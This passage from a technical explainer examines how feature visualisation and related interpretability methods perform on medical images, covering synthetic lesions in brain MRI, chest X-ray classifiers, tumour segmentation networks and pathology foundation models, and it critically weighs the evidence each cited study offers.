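The last step is to compare the synthetic pictures with the unit's dataset examples. A pattern that appears in both is a reasonable candidate for what the unit responds to, while one that appears only in the synthetic pictures may be an artefact or something missing from the dataset. It helps to include some real images that activate the unit moderately, since its strongest examples can be unlike its typical ones.

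The engineer should also compare the activation values that synthetic and real images produce. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) studies a model that predicts human brain activity from the activations of a large vision transformer. Bladon and Bent synthesised images to maximise the predicted response of seven brain regions. As neuroscience would suggest, the images for a region known to respond to faces had face-like features, and the patterns for the early visual areas grew larger and more complex along the chain. But the images for the face region raised its predicted activity to about four times the level for a photograph of a face. Such images exaggerate what the unit responds to and are a poor guide to typical inputs. If a synthetic image gives a pneumonia logit of 40 and no real X-ray exceeds 8, the people who see the image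 should also see both numbers.

### Settings to record

Others can reproduce a visualisation only if its maker has recorded the choices behind it. In the table below, the crops, noise and optimiser are those Fel and colleagues published for MACO, and the other entries are invented for a pneumonia classifier.

| Setting | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Version of the weights and preparation of the input | Version 2.1, greyscale, brightness scaled to 0–1 |
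| Unit | Layer and number, or class, and whether logit or probability | Pneumonia logit |
| Starting images | Type, number and random seeds | Random phases, seeds 1 to 10 |
| Image form | Size, and whether the program changes pixels, waves or a generator's code | 512 by 512 pixels, wave phases only |
| Regulariser or prior | Formula and λ, or the source of the reference images or generator | Magnitudes averaged over 10,000 training X-rays |
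| Transformations | Type and range | Crops averaging 25% of the image, noise of up to ±0.1 |
| Optimiser | Name, step size and number of steps | NAdam, 1.0, 256 steps |
| Selection | Number of runs made and shown | 10 made, all shown |
| Activation | Values for the pictures and for the strongest real images | 11 to 13, against 8 for the highest real X-ray |

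## Use on X-rays and brain scans

In medical imaging, feature visualisation worked best when researchers drew artificial lesions on brain scans and trained networks to detect them. The resulting pictures showed the shapes of the lesions. On real medical tasks, it has usually produced a texture that nobody could identify with confidence, even when the network was accurate.

### Artificial lesions in brain scans

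Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses magnetic fields and radio waves to produce a stack of grey slices through the body. For *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022), Eitel, Melkonyan and Ritter made two data sets from 136,080 slices of brain MRI scans in UK Biobank, a large health database. In one set, they added round lesions with soft edges to about half of the slices, and in the other they added squares with sharp edges. They trained a small network with five convolutional layers on each set to distinguish altered slices from unaltered ones. They also trained a three-dimensional version to tell men's brains from women's, using whole scans of 1,854 people.

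| Network | Data | Balanced accuracy | Pictures of inner channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round lesions | 136,080 slices | 99.61% | Round spots and honeycombs |
| Square lesions | 136,080 slices | 99.35% | Squares and rectangles |
| Sex | 1,854 whole scans | 92.22% | Blurred, ambiguous textures |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two classes, so a network can't score well just by always choosing the more common one.

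For each network, the program started from random noise and maximised one channel at a time. The published comparison shows three randomly chosen channels from each layer, not just those with the clearest pictures. In the first layer, all three networks produced wavy stripes, much as networks trained on photographs do. The second layer's pictures looked like woven cloth, with round spots in one lesion network and square spots in the other. In the third layer, one picture from the square-lesion network was full of rectangles of different sizes, most of them nearly square, and one from the round-lesion network looked like a honeycomb. The squares had sharp edges and the circles had soft ones, matching the lesions. The shapes repeat because the program maximised each channel's average activation, so the repetition does not mean that real slices were covered in lesions.

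An artificial lesion makes a good test because the right answer is known. If a picture for a real disease shows a strange texture, either the method has failed or the network relies on that texture, and nobody can tell which. In this experiment the lesions were the only systematic difference between the classes, so a network that was right more than 99% of the time must have detected them. Using two lesion shapes also helps to rule out the possibility that a regulariser or a quirk of the network's design produced squares whatever the network had learned. The two lesion networks had the same design, and the shapes in the pictures changed when the shapes of the lesions did.

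The test was still easy, because the lesions were compact and regular, and each set had a single shape with an everyday name. Finding them is weak evidence that the method would reveal a cue spread thinly over the whole brain, such as slight shrinkage. Eitel and colleagues also knew which shape they had planted when they judged the pictures. A stricter test would have been to show unlabelled pictures to someone who did not know the shape and ask what the lesions looked like.

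The sex classifier was right 92% of the time, so it had learned something, but its pictures did not show what. Eitel and colleagues suspect that it needed more data. They cite earlier work in which sex classifiers had still not reached their best accuracy with 8,000 scans, and they expect the pictures to become clearer as a network improves. They suggest that developers could use this clarity to check whether a model is suitable for clinical use. Their comparison supports this only weakly, because the sex classifier differed from the lesion networks in its task, number of examples and use of three dimensions, any of which could have blurred the pictures. A later experiment on chest X-rays, which changed only how much of the network was trained, found the opposite.

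### Better classifiers with less readable pictures

Carloni's doctoral thesis, *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (2025), trained VGG16, an older network originally trained on photographs, on ChestX-ray14, the collection of 112,120 X-rays that also supplied CheXNet's images. One version sorted X-rays into those with any of 13 findings and those with none, as a hospital might do to decide which scans a radiologist should read first. Another predicted the patient's sex. Carloni trained each version in two ways, both starting from the weights learned from photographs. The first method changed only the final layer's weights, while the second could change all of them.

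Full retraining raised accuracy from 66.76% to 68.98% for findings and from 79.79% to 95.81% for sex, but the class visualisations became more abstract and harder to interpret.

The result for findings is weak evidence, because even the better network was wrong about almost one X-ray in three and may have learned too little for its pictures to reveal much. The sex classifier is a much stronger case. It was wrong only about once in 24 X-rays, so it must have been using something in the images, yet its pictures revealed less than those of the version that was wrong once in five. A developer who took clarity as a sign of a well-trained model, as Eitel and colleagues hoped it would be, would have chosen the worse classifier.

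Carloni studied the prediction of patients' sex because a network that can predict personal details from an anonymised scan threatens privacy. The visualisations might have shown which parts of the image revealed the patient's sex. Carloni suspects that the network used shortcuts, but the visualisations could not show whether it did. High accuracy doesn't require a shortcut, because men's and women's chests also differ visibly on X-rays, for example in the amount of breast tissue.

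Carloni attributes the loss of readability to differences between scans and photographs. The fixed weights may also explain part of the change. A network that keeps its photograph filters can only build pictures from patterns that suit photographs, which people find familiar. Full retraining can replace those patterns with ones that suit X-rays. If that happened, the earlier pictures were easier to read but no more informative about chests.

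When Carloni visualised the "female" output of the version with fixed weights, the picture also varied greatly with the step size, the amount of jitter and the weight decay. Pictures from networks trained on photographs had been broadly stable under similar changes. This makes a single picture hard to interpret, because a shape that disappears when the step size changes may come more from the optimisation than from the classifier.

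Carloni judged the pictures by eye and did not measure how well other people could interpret them. The experiments used simple activation maximisation on one older network, so they do not show how a newer method such as MACO would perform on the same X-rays. Carloni concludes only that simple activation maximisation was not enough for these classifiers and that medical imaging needs more advanced methods.

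### Making the picture look more like a scan

One possible remedy is to give the program more information about what a scan looks like. Carloni averaged more than 86,000 chest X-rays and found that the result was still plainly a chest, with a bright column for the spine, a dark lung on each side, collarbones above and a bright abdomen below. Photographs have no such common layout. Carloni tried to exploit it with four new penalties, which join the usual objective in one formula:

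L = L_C + λ₁L_H + λ₂L_N + λ₃L_S + λ₄L_F

The program minimises L. L_C is the negative of the class activation, so lowering it raises the activation. The other terms, each with its own weight λ, measure how far the picture differs from an X-ray in its mix of greys (H), noise (N), symmetry (S) and spatial frequencies (F).

The symmetry penalty compares the left half of the picture with a mirror image of the right half. Suppose a row of four pixels has brightness 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. The left half is (0.2, 0.9) and the mirrored right half is (0.2, 0.3), so the squared differences are 0 and 0.36, and their average is 0.18. The program can remove this penalty by making the second and third pixels equal. On a chest X-ray, however, the heart lies mostly on one side, and so do many signs of disease. If a classifier responds to a cloudy patch in one lung, or to a letter printed in one corner, the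 program can reduce the penalty by erasing that feature or copying it to the other side.

The histogram penalty compares the proportion of the picture at each level of grey with a target, which is a smooth curve fitted to the greys of the average X-ray. It measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two sets of proportions p and q is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all grey levels. Swapping p and q changes the result, so Carloni averages the two versions. If the target were half dark and half bright, a picture that was 90% dark would have a penalty of about 0.44, and one that was 50% dark would have none. But the penalty does not depend on where the greys are, so shuffling an X-ray's pixels would not change its value.

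The noise penalty encourages the generated picture to have the grain of a real X-ray. The number of X-ray photons that reach each part of the detector varies randomly, with a variance equal to the mean. Where 100 photons arrive on average, the variance is also 100, so counts typically differ from the average by about 10. Carloni's program calculates the mean and variance of the brightness in each patch of five by five pixels and penalises the squared difference between them. However, the rule applies to photon counts, while a network processes brightness values on some chosen scale. Multiplying every value by 10 multiplies the mean by 10 but the variance by 100, so the same picture can satisfy the rule on one scale and break it on another. The penalty also encourages some fine static, which most other regularisers suppress.

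The frequency penalty compares the strength of each wave in the picture with its strength in the average X-ray. MACO uses a similar idea, but it measures the waves in each real image and then averages their strengths, whereas Carloni averaged the images first. Suppose two X-rays contain the same fine stripes, but the bright lines in one fall where the dark lines are in the other. The stripes have a strength of 1 in both, so the average strength is 1. In the average image, they cancel out and their strength is 0. Ribs and blood vessels do not line up exactly between patients, so the average X-ray has less fine detail than a typical one. The penalty therefore discourages detail that real X-rays contain and that a radiologist may need.

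Carloni found it hard to balance the four penalties, and the pictures generally became no easier to interpret. Better weights might not have been enough, because the penalties describe what chest X-rays have in common, while a classifier depends on how they differ. The average X-ray, for example, would score very well on symmetry, greys and waves, although it contains no clear sign of any disease.

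An earlier study of brain tumours had the same difficulty. In *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2020) used a regulariser that rewarded pictures for resembling the average brain scan in style. Strengthening it made the pictures more elliptical, like the outline of a brain, but that outline came from the regulariser, not the network. They also found that shifting the image by two or three pixels between steps, a standard method, removed much of the fine noise. It was unclear to them what changing these settings meant medically.

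Standard regularisers can behave differently on scans. When Eitel and colleagues compared several of them on the square-lesion network, rotating and shifting the image left artefacts at its edges. An edge-preserving filter smoothed the image too much, possibly because so much of a brain slice is dark background. Total variation had a subtler effect. Their "jitter" changed the image's brightness instead of its position, so anyone repeating the work needs to know more than the name of the setting.

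### Networks that outline brain tumours

Natekar and colleagues trained three *segmentation* networks, which label every pixel of a scan instead of giving one answer for the whole image. The networks learned to outline a tumour and its parts from BraTS 2018, a public collection of brain-tumour MRI scans. The team measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the network's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect match scores 1. The networks scored 0.74 to 0.83 for the whole tumour and 0.52 to 0.69 for the part that brightens after an injection of contrast dye.

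These networks take four types of MRI image at once, so each feature visualisation consists of four grey pictures. Adding regularisers replaced noisy, repeating patterns with distinct shapes and textures. Natekar and colleagues suggest that these may represent tumour structures, but say it is unclear whether they reflect what the filters detect. They found the patterns harder to interpret than those from networks trained on photographs.

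Another part of the study, which used a method called *network dissection*, suggests that the filters themselves had some meaning. For each filter, the researchers marked where the highest 1% of its activations across all the scans occurred, then compared the marked regions with the experts' outlines. Some filters responded most strongly to the whole tumour, others to the swelling around it, and one to the brain's white and grey matter, although the training labels did not include these tissues. People could name what the filters responded to because the method placed the activations on real anatomy. However, the researchers identified the unlabelled tissues by eye, and the results look somewhat tidier than the raw activations because they removed specks and kept only the largest connected region.

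Comparing a filter's feature visualisation with the areas it marks in real scans can help a radiologist interpret an obscure texture. If the filter marks swelling in hundreds of scans, the texture may be how the network represents swelling. If another filter with a similar texture marks the edge of the skull, the texture alone is a poor guide. Natekar and colleagues proposed making this comparison for each filter but left it for future work.

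### "Prototypes" of tumour types

Some researchers have read much more into such pictures. In *Deep learning and transfer learning for brain tumor detection and classification* (2024), Rustom, Moroze and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early network for classifying photographs, to sort MRI slices into normal brains and three types of brain tumour. They used a DeepDream program to make a visualisation of each class, which they called a "prototype" or "feature print", by analogy with a fingerprint. The print for astrocytomas repeated a knot-like shape, and the print for oligodendrogliomas repeated a more bulbous one. The print for oligoastrocytomas, an outdated category for tumours that seemed to mix the other two types, contained both shapes. The print for normal brains had no clear shape.

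The researchers had also trained versions of the network on almost 3,000 pictures of animals, many of them camouflaged, before training them on tumour images. They thought that finding a hidden animal might be good practice for finding a tumour among healthy tissue. This raised accuracy from 83.85% to 92.20% on T2 images, one of two types of MRI in the study. On the other type, T1, accuracy rose from 85.99% to 87.50%, which could easily have been chance. The prints became sharper for both types, and Rustom and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks had become better at generalising. But the T1 prints sharpened without a clear gain in accuracy, so sharpness is not a reliable sign of improvement.

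"Prototype" is also too strong a word for these prints. Before the camouflage training, the T1 network had been trained on 15 images of oligoastrocytomas and correctly identified only 12.5% of oligoastrocytomas. It still produced a print with the expected mixture of knots and bulbs, so the print does not show a pattern that allowed the network to recognise the tumour reliably. "Knots" and "bulbs" could also describe many textures, and a viewer who knows that a tumour type is "mixed" may be inclined to see a mixture.

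The shapeless print for normal brains is just as hard to interpret. Rustom and colleagues suggest that the network associates normal brains with a lack of distinct features. But all the normal scans came from one hospital system, while most of the tumour scans came from public collections with slightly different formatting, and the researchers acknowledge that these differences may have influenced the network. A shapeless print could come from a network that responds to the absence of a tumour or from one that responds to some faint property of the hospital's images.

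*COVID-19 lung CT image segmentation using deep learning methods* (2021) presents a single DeepDream image from a network that outlines infected tissue. From this one image, it reports an apparent pattern that separates infected from healthy lung, but it doesn't explain what the pattern is, so a doctor has nothing to compare with a patient's scan.

### Measuring the change instead of naming the picture

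In *Towards Interpretability of Segmentation Networks by analyzing DeepDreams*, Couteaux, Nempont and colleagues (2019) studied networks that outline liver tumours in computed tomography (CT) scans, which a computer assembles from X-rays taken at many angles. Their program changes an input image to increase the activation of a chosen neuron. As the image changes, the program measures its features and plots each one as a curve, which avoids the need to name a texture.

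In an invented example, a program gradually alters a liver scan to raise the network's output for "tumour", and at each step measures the region that the network labels as tumour. The region's average brightness falls from 110 to 70, while its sphericity, which is 1 for a perfect ball, stays near 0.6. The curves of these two measurements suggest that the network is sensitive to brightness and much less sensitive to roundness. A doctor can compare this with what is known about liver tumours without interpreting a strange picture.

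The method also makes better use of a real starting image. Readers interpret only the changes to that image, so the unchanged parts are much less likely to mislead them than in an ordinary feature visualisation.

The review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2020) describes a controlled experiment in which Couteaux and colleagues tested the method on networks trained on real tumours and networks trained on synthetic ones. Those trained on real tumours were more sensitive to clinically relevant features, while those trained on synthetic tumours also responded to other features. The review adds that the method found sensitivity to brightness and sphericity, as medical knowledge would suggest.

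Curves are easier to compare than textures, but they cover only the features that somebody chose to measure. If the network relied on a scanner artefact that was not on the list, no curve would show it directly. A flat curve may mean that the network does not respond to roundness, or that the region was already round enough at the start. Running the program from several scans with regions of different shapes would help to distinguish these cases.

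### Why scans are harder than photographs

Carloni gives several reasons why a method that works on photographs works less well on scans. Most X-ray, CT and MRI images are grey, so each pixel has one number instead of the three in a colour photograph. Medical images are also scarcer than photographs. Because every chest has much the same layout, the differences between diseases are small. Pneumonia and fluid in the lungs, for example, may differ only in subtle details, whereas a network can tell aeroplanes from cats by their large, obvious shapes.

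A simple calculation shows how a common layout can make a visualisation harder to read. Think of each X-ray as a template t, which is the same for everyone, plus a small deviation d for the individual patient. A unit that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results has the activation

a = w · (t + d) = w · t + w · d

where w is the list of weights and the dot stands for multiplying pixel by pixel and adding up. The first part, w · t, is the same for every patient and cannot help to separate the sick from the healthy. Training therefore has no reason to make the weights resemble a chest. It only needs weights that respond to the deviations. When a program maximises this unit, it turns pixels with positive weights white and pixels with negative weights black, whatever a chest looks like. If pneumonia raises the brightness of a patch of lung from 0.30 to 0.35, the picture may show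 that patch at 1. The ribs, heart and healthy lung that would help a radiologist to make sense of it may be missing altogether. Real networks are more complicated, but they too can ignore whatever all their training images share.

The nature of the cue seems to matter more than greyness, uniform anatomy or scarce data. The brain slices with artificial lesions were also grey and had similar anatomy, yet the squares and circles were easy to recognise, so those two properties are not enough to make a visualisation unreadable. Scarcity is not a full explanation either, because Carloni trained on 86,524 X-rays. A square has sharp edges and a familiar name, while the anatomical differences between men's and women's brains are spread out and have no simple shape.

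CT scans of the abdomen add another difficulty because neighbouring organs often have similar brightness, which can make even the boundary of the liver hard to find (Delmoral and Tavares, 2024, *Semantic Segmentation of CT Liver Structures*). Many scans are also three-dimensional. Natekar and colleagues used only two-dimensional networks because they were unsure whether people could make sense of three-dimensional results slice by slice. Eitel and colleagues thought the extra dimension made little difference, but their only three-dimensional network was the sex classifier, whose pictures they could not interpret.

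The pictures are also hard for readers to interpret. When Carloni visualised the class "llama" in a photograph network, the picture included wire fences, which anyone can recognise as separate from the animal. Few people can make the same judgement about a bright smear in a picture for "pneumonia", which might be fluid, an implant, a trace of the scanner or a product of the optimisation. A radiologist is more likely than an engineer to judge correctly, but radiologists learn from real scans, not synthetic textures. Natekar and colleagues concluded that radiologists would have to help work out which regularisers produce medically useful pictures.

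As a next step between artificial squares and vague differences, Eitel and colleagues suggest studying diseases with a distinctive visible sign. In progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare brain disease, part of the brainstem shrinks until its outline looks like a hummingbird. If a network detected the disease from that outline, a neurologist would know what to look for in the visualisation. An engineer could also repeat the artificial-lesion test on a hospital's own scans, making the lesions fainter and less regular each time and retraining the network. Once people could no longer recognise the lesions in the visualisations, although the network still detected them, the engineer would have a rough idea of how subtle a cue the method can reveal.

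## Use on tissue slides in pathology

Tissue slides suit feature visualisation better than X-rays and brain scans in at least one respect. Activation maximisation tends to fill a picture with a repeated texture, which looks quite like tissue under a microscope but nothing like a chest X-ray. Fat, for example, appears on a slide as a field of large, empty-looking bubbles with thin walls. Pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue, learn to recognise many such textures, and where a texture appears in the image rarely matters.

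To prepare a slide, a laboratory cuts a very thin section of tissue and usually stains it with two dyes. Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most other material pink. A scan of the slide can measure 100,000 pixels on each side, which is too large for a network to process at once, so a program cuts it into small squares called patches. Researchers now often pass these patches to a *foundation model*, a large network that others have trained on millions of unlabelled patches. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers, and a much smaller classifier uses those numbers to make a prediction.

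### Synthetic pictures of nine tissues and eleven cancers

In *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) report what seems to be the first systematic test of feature visualisation on a model of this kind. They used the foundation model UNI, a vision transformer with 24 layers, and kept its weights fixed. They trained a linear classifier on top of it, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of UNI's output numbers.

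One version of the classifier sorted patches from 86 colorectal cancer slides into nine classes: fat, empty background, debris, lymphocytes (a type of immune cell), mucus, smooth muscle, normal bowel lining, tumour, and stroma, the fibrous tissue around a tumour. Other versions sorted tumour patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection, into five, eight or eleven types of cancer. The nine-class version classified 92% of patches correctly and the eleven-cancer version 86%, although each patch is only about a tenth of a millimetre across.

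The researchers then made class visualisations for the nine tissues and the eleven cancers, adjusting the waves that make up each image instead of its pixels over 8,192 steps. Four pathologists, one of them board-certified, labelled real patches and these visualisations in random order without knowing the correct answers. For each image, they picked a class from the list or marked it as uncertain.

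Fat, lymphocytes, normal bowel lining and tumour remained recognisable in the synthetic pictures. The pictures for lymphocytes showed densely packed small nuclei, and those for tumour showed crowded, irregular glands. The pathologists often confused stroma with smooth muscle, which both stain pink and contain long, thin cells.

They had much more trouble with the cancers. They mistook pictures of breast cancer for kidney cancer, and pictures of kidney cancer and melanoma for lymphoma. Adenocarcinomas, cancers that form glands, were hard to tell apart because the pictures for colon, lung and prostate all showed similar glands. The results improved when the researchers merged the adenocarcinomas into one class.

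Real patches scored higher than class visualisations in all 42 comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.59 on measures with a maximum of 1. The researchers applied seven measures of accuracy and agreement to three sets of labels (nine tissues, eleven cancers, and the cancers with adenocarcinomas merged), each with and without the uncertain answers, so these were not 42 separate experiments. To test whether chance could explain the differences, they shuffled the tags "real" and "synthetic" within each class 10,000 times, and no shuffle produced a difference as large as the observed one. This test accounts for chance differences between images but not between pathologists, so four other pathologists might have given different results.

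Some of the gap may come from the wave-based method that Gustav and colleagues used to make the pictures. Fel and colleagues had found that this method works poorly on vision transformers. MACO or VITAL might have produced more readable pictures of UNI's classes, but Gustav and colleagues did not compare methods.

The cancer classifier was right 86% of the time, so it must also use differences that the class visualisations did not convey to the pathologists. These could be subtle features of the tumours. They could also be traces of where the slides came from, because hospitals stain and scan tissue differently and the researchers did not standardise the colours of the cancer patches. The visualisations don't show which explanation is right.

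Gustav and colleagues warn that the colours in their pictures do not represent the two stains and come partly from the optimisation. They advise readers to go by texture, cell density and cell arrangement instead. This is sensible advice for recognising tissue, but it makes it harder to notice when a classifier relies on colour. If a classifier relied on an unusual shade of pink from one hospital, the only sign of it in the picture might be a colour that readers had learned to ignore.

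### How an activation atlas is built

A class visualisation covers a single logit. An *activation atlas* is a map of what one layer represents across a whole collection of images. Gustav and colleagues built theirs in five steps:

1. The program runs the training patches through the network and records the activations at one layer. For a vision transformer, it can use the class token, a list of numbers that gathers information from the whole patch.
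2. It gives every patch a position on a flat map, placing patches with similar activations close together.
3. It cuts the map into a grid, which was 10 by 10 for the tissues and 20 by 20 for the cancers.
4. It averages the activations of all the patches in each grid cell.
5. For each cell, it starts from a random image and changes it until its activations are as close as possible to that average.

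The finished pictures, arranged in the same grid, form the atlas.

Suppose the list of activations has only two numbers, and a cell contains three patches with activations (4, 0), (3, 1) and (5, 2). Their average is (4, 1). The program measures how far an image is from this target by adding up the squared differences. An image with activations (2, 2) scores 4 + 1 = 5, and one with (4, 2) scores 1, so the second is a better match. Because the target is an average of real activations and not the highest possible value, the resulting image should be less exaggerated than a class visualisation.

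Averaging activations can still mislead. If a grid cell on the border between two regions contains fat patches with activations (8, 0) and lymphocyte patches with (0, 8), the average could be (4, 4), which neither tissue produces. The resulting picture might show a blend that pathologists never see on a slide.

The flat map also distorts the relationships between patches. On a flat surface, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another. If a network represents four tissues as equally different, any flat map must place some of them closer together than others. Gustav and colleagues used t-SNE, which is designed to keep each patch near its closest neighbours and does not preserve longer distances. Its settings and starting positions can also change the layout. A wide gap between two regions of the atlas therefore does not measure how differently the network represents them,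 and the network does not necessarily confuse two cancers that lie side by side.

The researchers also tried UMAP, another method for making such maps, but it produced compact clusters separated by large empty areas. They preferred t-SNE because it showed gradual transitions between tissues. The atlas is smooth partly because of that choice.

The atlas also depends on the choice of layer. In UNI's early layers, the pictures showed simple patterns and the tissues were poorly separated. In the last layers, the pictures were more detailed but more fragmented. The researchers chose layer 14 as a compromise. UNI then processes the patch through ten more layers before passing its output to the classifier, so some of what the atlas shows may have no effect on the prediction.

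### Agreement between pathologists

The same four pathologists labelled the pictures in the atlases. For the nine tissues, their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.58. This statistic corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of pathologists who agree on a picture, averaged over all pictures. Four pathologists form six pairs, so if three choose "tumour" and one chooses "mucus", three of the six pairs agree and the picture counts as 0.5. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by squaring each label's share of all the answers and adding up the squares. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. If the pathologists used nine labels equally often, Pₑ would be 9 × (1/9)² = 0.11, and a kappa of 0.58 would mean that a pair agreed on about 63% of the pictures on average.

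Agreement was generally lower when there were more cancer types and they were more alike. The figures may overstate agreement for the cancer atlases, because the calculation leaves out any picture that a pathologist marked as uncertain. In at least one atlas, this removed more than half of the pictures.

Kappa measures how readable the pictures are, not how faithful they are to the network. If the synthetic picture for "lymphocytes" were replaced with a textbook photograph of lymphocytes, all four pathologists would probably agree on it and kappa would rise, but the picture would contain no information about the network. A picture could also accurately show a pattern that strongly affects the network and still leave pathologists divided, because the pattern has no name in their field. Gustav and colleagues say that they assessed agreement, not causal faithfulness.

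The pathologists' labels are more informative when they match the class that the program maximised. If the program starts from noise, raises the "fat" logit and produces an image that pathologists recognise as fat, the logit evidently responds to fat-like textures. It may also respond to other cues, such as scanner artefacts, but the pathologists in this study could not report these because their list of answers contained only tissues or cancers and "uncertain".

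The researchers also used the classifier's gradients to estimate which class the real activations in each cell supported most. For the nine tissues, these estimates agreed with the pathologists about as well as the pathologists agreed with one another. This connects the pictures to the classifier more directly than kappa does, but it mainly shows that cells full of fat patches produce pictures that look like fat. It doesn't show which property of those patches the classifier uses. Gustav and colleagues therefore describe the pictures as exploratory summaries and warn against treating them as diagnostic images or as causal explanations of the model's decisions.

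### A stronger conclusion from endometrial slides

Mohammadi, Cooper and colleagues (2022) drew a much bolder conclusion from three pictures in an earlier study, *Weakly supervised learning and interpretability for endometrial whole slide image diagnosis*. They trained a model on biopsies from the lining of the womb to sort whole slides into three categories: malignant, benign or other, and too little tissue for a diagnosis. It classified 87% of 911 test slides correctly and detected 90% of the malignant ones.

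The researchers made one class visualisation for each of the three logits, starting from an image of zeros. Their pathologists thought the picture for "malignant" strongly resembled epithelial cells, which line organs and form glands, because it contained roundish shapes with round nuclei and clear borders. Endometrial cancer arises from epithelial cells, so the resemblance was encouraging. Attribution maps also highlighted epithelium as evidence of malignancy, even on benign slides that the model classified correctly. The researchers suggest that the model may distinguish normal from abnormal arrangements of these cells, as pathologists do.

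Mohammadi and colleagues concluded from the picture and the maps that the model was "highly unlikely" to rely on a spurious cue such as differences in staining. This does not follow, because a model can respond to both epithelium and staining, and a picture of epithelium does not rule out a response to staining. The pathologists also discussed the pictures with the researchers, whereas the pathologists in the later study labelled the pictures blind.

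The study's test results give better evidence on staining, and obtaining them did not require feature visualisation. The researchers used all slides from two of the eight staining laboratories only for testing. These slides made up 694 of the 911 in the test set, yet the model was slightly more accurate on the test set than on validation slides from the other six laboratories. A model that depended heavily on the staining practices of particular laboratories would probably have done worse.

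### Comparing features with gene activity

Researchers can also reduce the role of opinion by comparing what a unit responds to with a biological measurement. In *Identifying transcriptomic correlates of histology using deep learning*, Badea and Stănescu (2020) used 1,670 slides of 39 normal tissues and measurements of gene activity from the same samples. They trained several networks to recognise the tissue, one of which, VGG16, classified 94% of test slides correctly.

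The researchers added up the activations of each of VGG16's 9,920 channels over a whole slide and checked whether the total correlated with each gene's activity. They found 27,671 channel-gene pairs with a correlation of at least 0.7, involving 995 genes. For some of these channels, they then placed a synthetic image beside a real slide and an antibody stain, which shows where the gene's protein occurs in the tissue.

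The method worked well on thyroid tissue. One channel had a correlation of 0.80 with PAX8, a gene that helps the thyroid develop and remains active in the cells around its follicles, which are small round sacs. The synthetic picture for this channel closely resembled thyroid follicles, except in colour.

Such a match can be misleading. Another channel had an even higher correlation, 0.93, with AMY2A, a gene for a digestive enzyme made in the pancreas, but it responded mainly to the connective tissue between the cells that make the enzyme. The correlation arose because both the enzyme and this type of connective tissue are plentiful in pancreas samples and scarce in others. When Badea and Stănescu accounted for the type of tissue, the correlation fell to 0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance.

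When all the pairs were tested in this way, about 45% showed no clear link beyond the type of tissue. Among the 2,176 pairs that passed stricter thresholds for correlation and gene activity, 69% showed no such link. A high correlation with a sensible gene is therefore weak evidence about what a channel detects, even when the synthetic picture looks like the right organ.

Their comparison of networks adds to the evidence that a more accurate network can be less interpretable. Accuracy on single patches was 78% for VGG16 and 81% for a version with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. But the number of pairs that passed the stricter thresholds fell from 2,176 to 51 in the version with batch normalisation.

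The pancreas error was possible because the researchers had one measurement of gene activity for each sample and did not know where in the tissue the gene was active. Newer equipment records where each gene's molecules are on the slide. Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, used such data to test eleven foundation models, eight trained on tissue and three on ordinary images. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each model, sorted its features into 3,000 groups, and looked for groups active in the same patches as the marker genes of 52 cell types.

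Their score also penalises groups that respond to several cell types. Suppose a group has a correlation of 0.6 with plasma cells, and plasma cells have a correlation of 0.5 with B cells because the two often occur together. A group that detected only plasma cells would have a correlation of about 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 with B cells. If the actual correlation is 0.4, the extra 0.1 suggests that the group also responds to B cells. The score subtracts three times this excess, so with only these two cell types it would be 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.3.

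The models trained on tissue scored between 0.30 and 0.37, and those trained on ordinary images scored between 0.21 and 0.23. UNI was in the leading group of six. This indirectly supports the atlases of Gustav and colleagues, because it suggests that UNI represents real cell types. It is weak evidence about any classifier built on UNI, which may ignore much of what UNI represents. The benchmark also covers cell types unevenly. Immune cells account for 31 of the 52 types, and fibroblasts, which make up much of the stroma, are missing because the equipment did not measure their main marker genes.

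### Finding and removing features of the scanner

Sparse features can also help researchers search a whole model for a known kind of fault. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) used 8,141 matched pairs of images of prostate cancer samples. The images in each pair differed in how the laboratory had prepared or scanned the sample. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 3,840 features on a foundation model's output, and then a linear classifier to tell the two sets of images apart. The features with the largest weights in this classifier were those most closely tied to the laboratory's procedure.

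The researchers set these features to zero and trained another classifier to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. This improved its performance on images from other procedures, although the best number of features to remove depended on which images the classifier would be used on. The features only partly separated the effects of the scanner from signs of disease, so removing a scanner-related feature may also remove some information about the disease.

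Activation maximisation would be poorly suited to this task, because an engineer would have to make thousands of pictures and someone would have to recognise a scanner in one of them. Witte and colleagues instead ranked all the features at once using labels they already had. They used dataset examples rather than synthetic pictures to show what a feature responded to. However, the ranking can only find faults for which somebody has labels, so it would miss a cue that nobody has thought of.

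Vilars and colleagues also describe PICASSO, in which pathologists interpret sparse features of another foundation model, Virchow2, and use them to audit and steer it. Such reviews take a lot of expert time, which is one reason Vilars and colleagues used gene activity instead.

### Editing real tissue with image generators

With an image generator, researchers can change a real patch and see whether the prediction changes. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) presents MoPaDi, a system built for this purpose. A network called the encoder compresses the patch into a code and also supplies the classifier's input. MoPaDi shifts the code, and a diffusion model rebuilds the patch from it. Apart from the diffusion model, the method is much like the one Cohen and colleagues used to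 make their X-ray clips.

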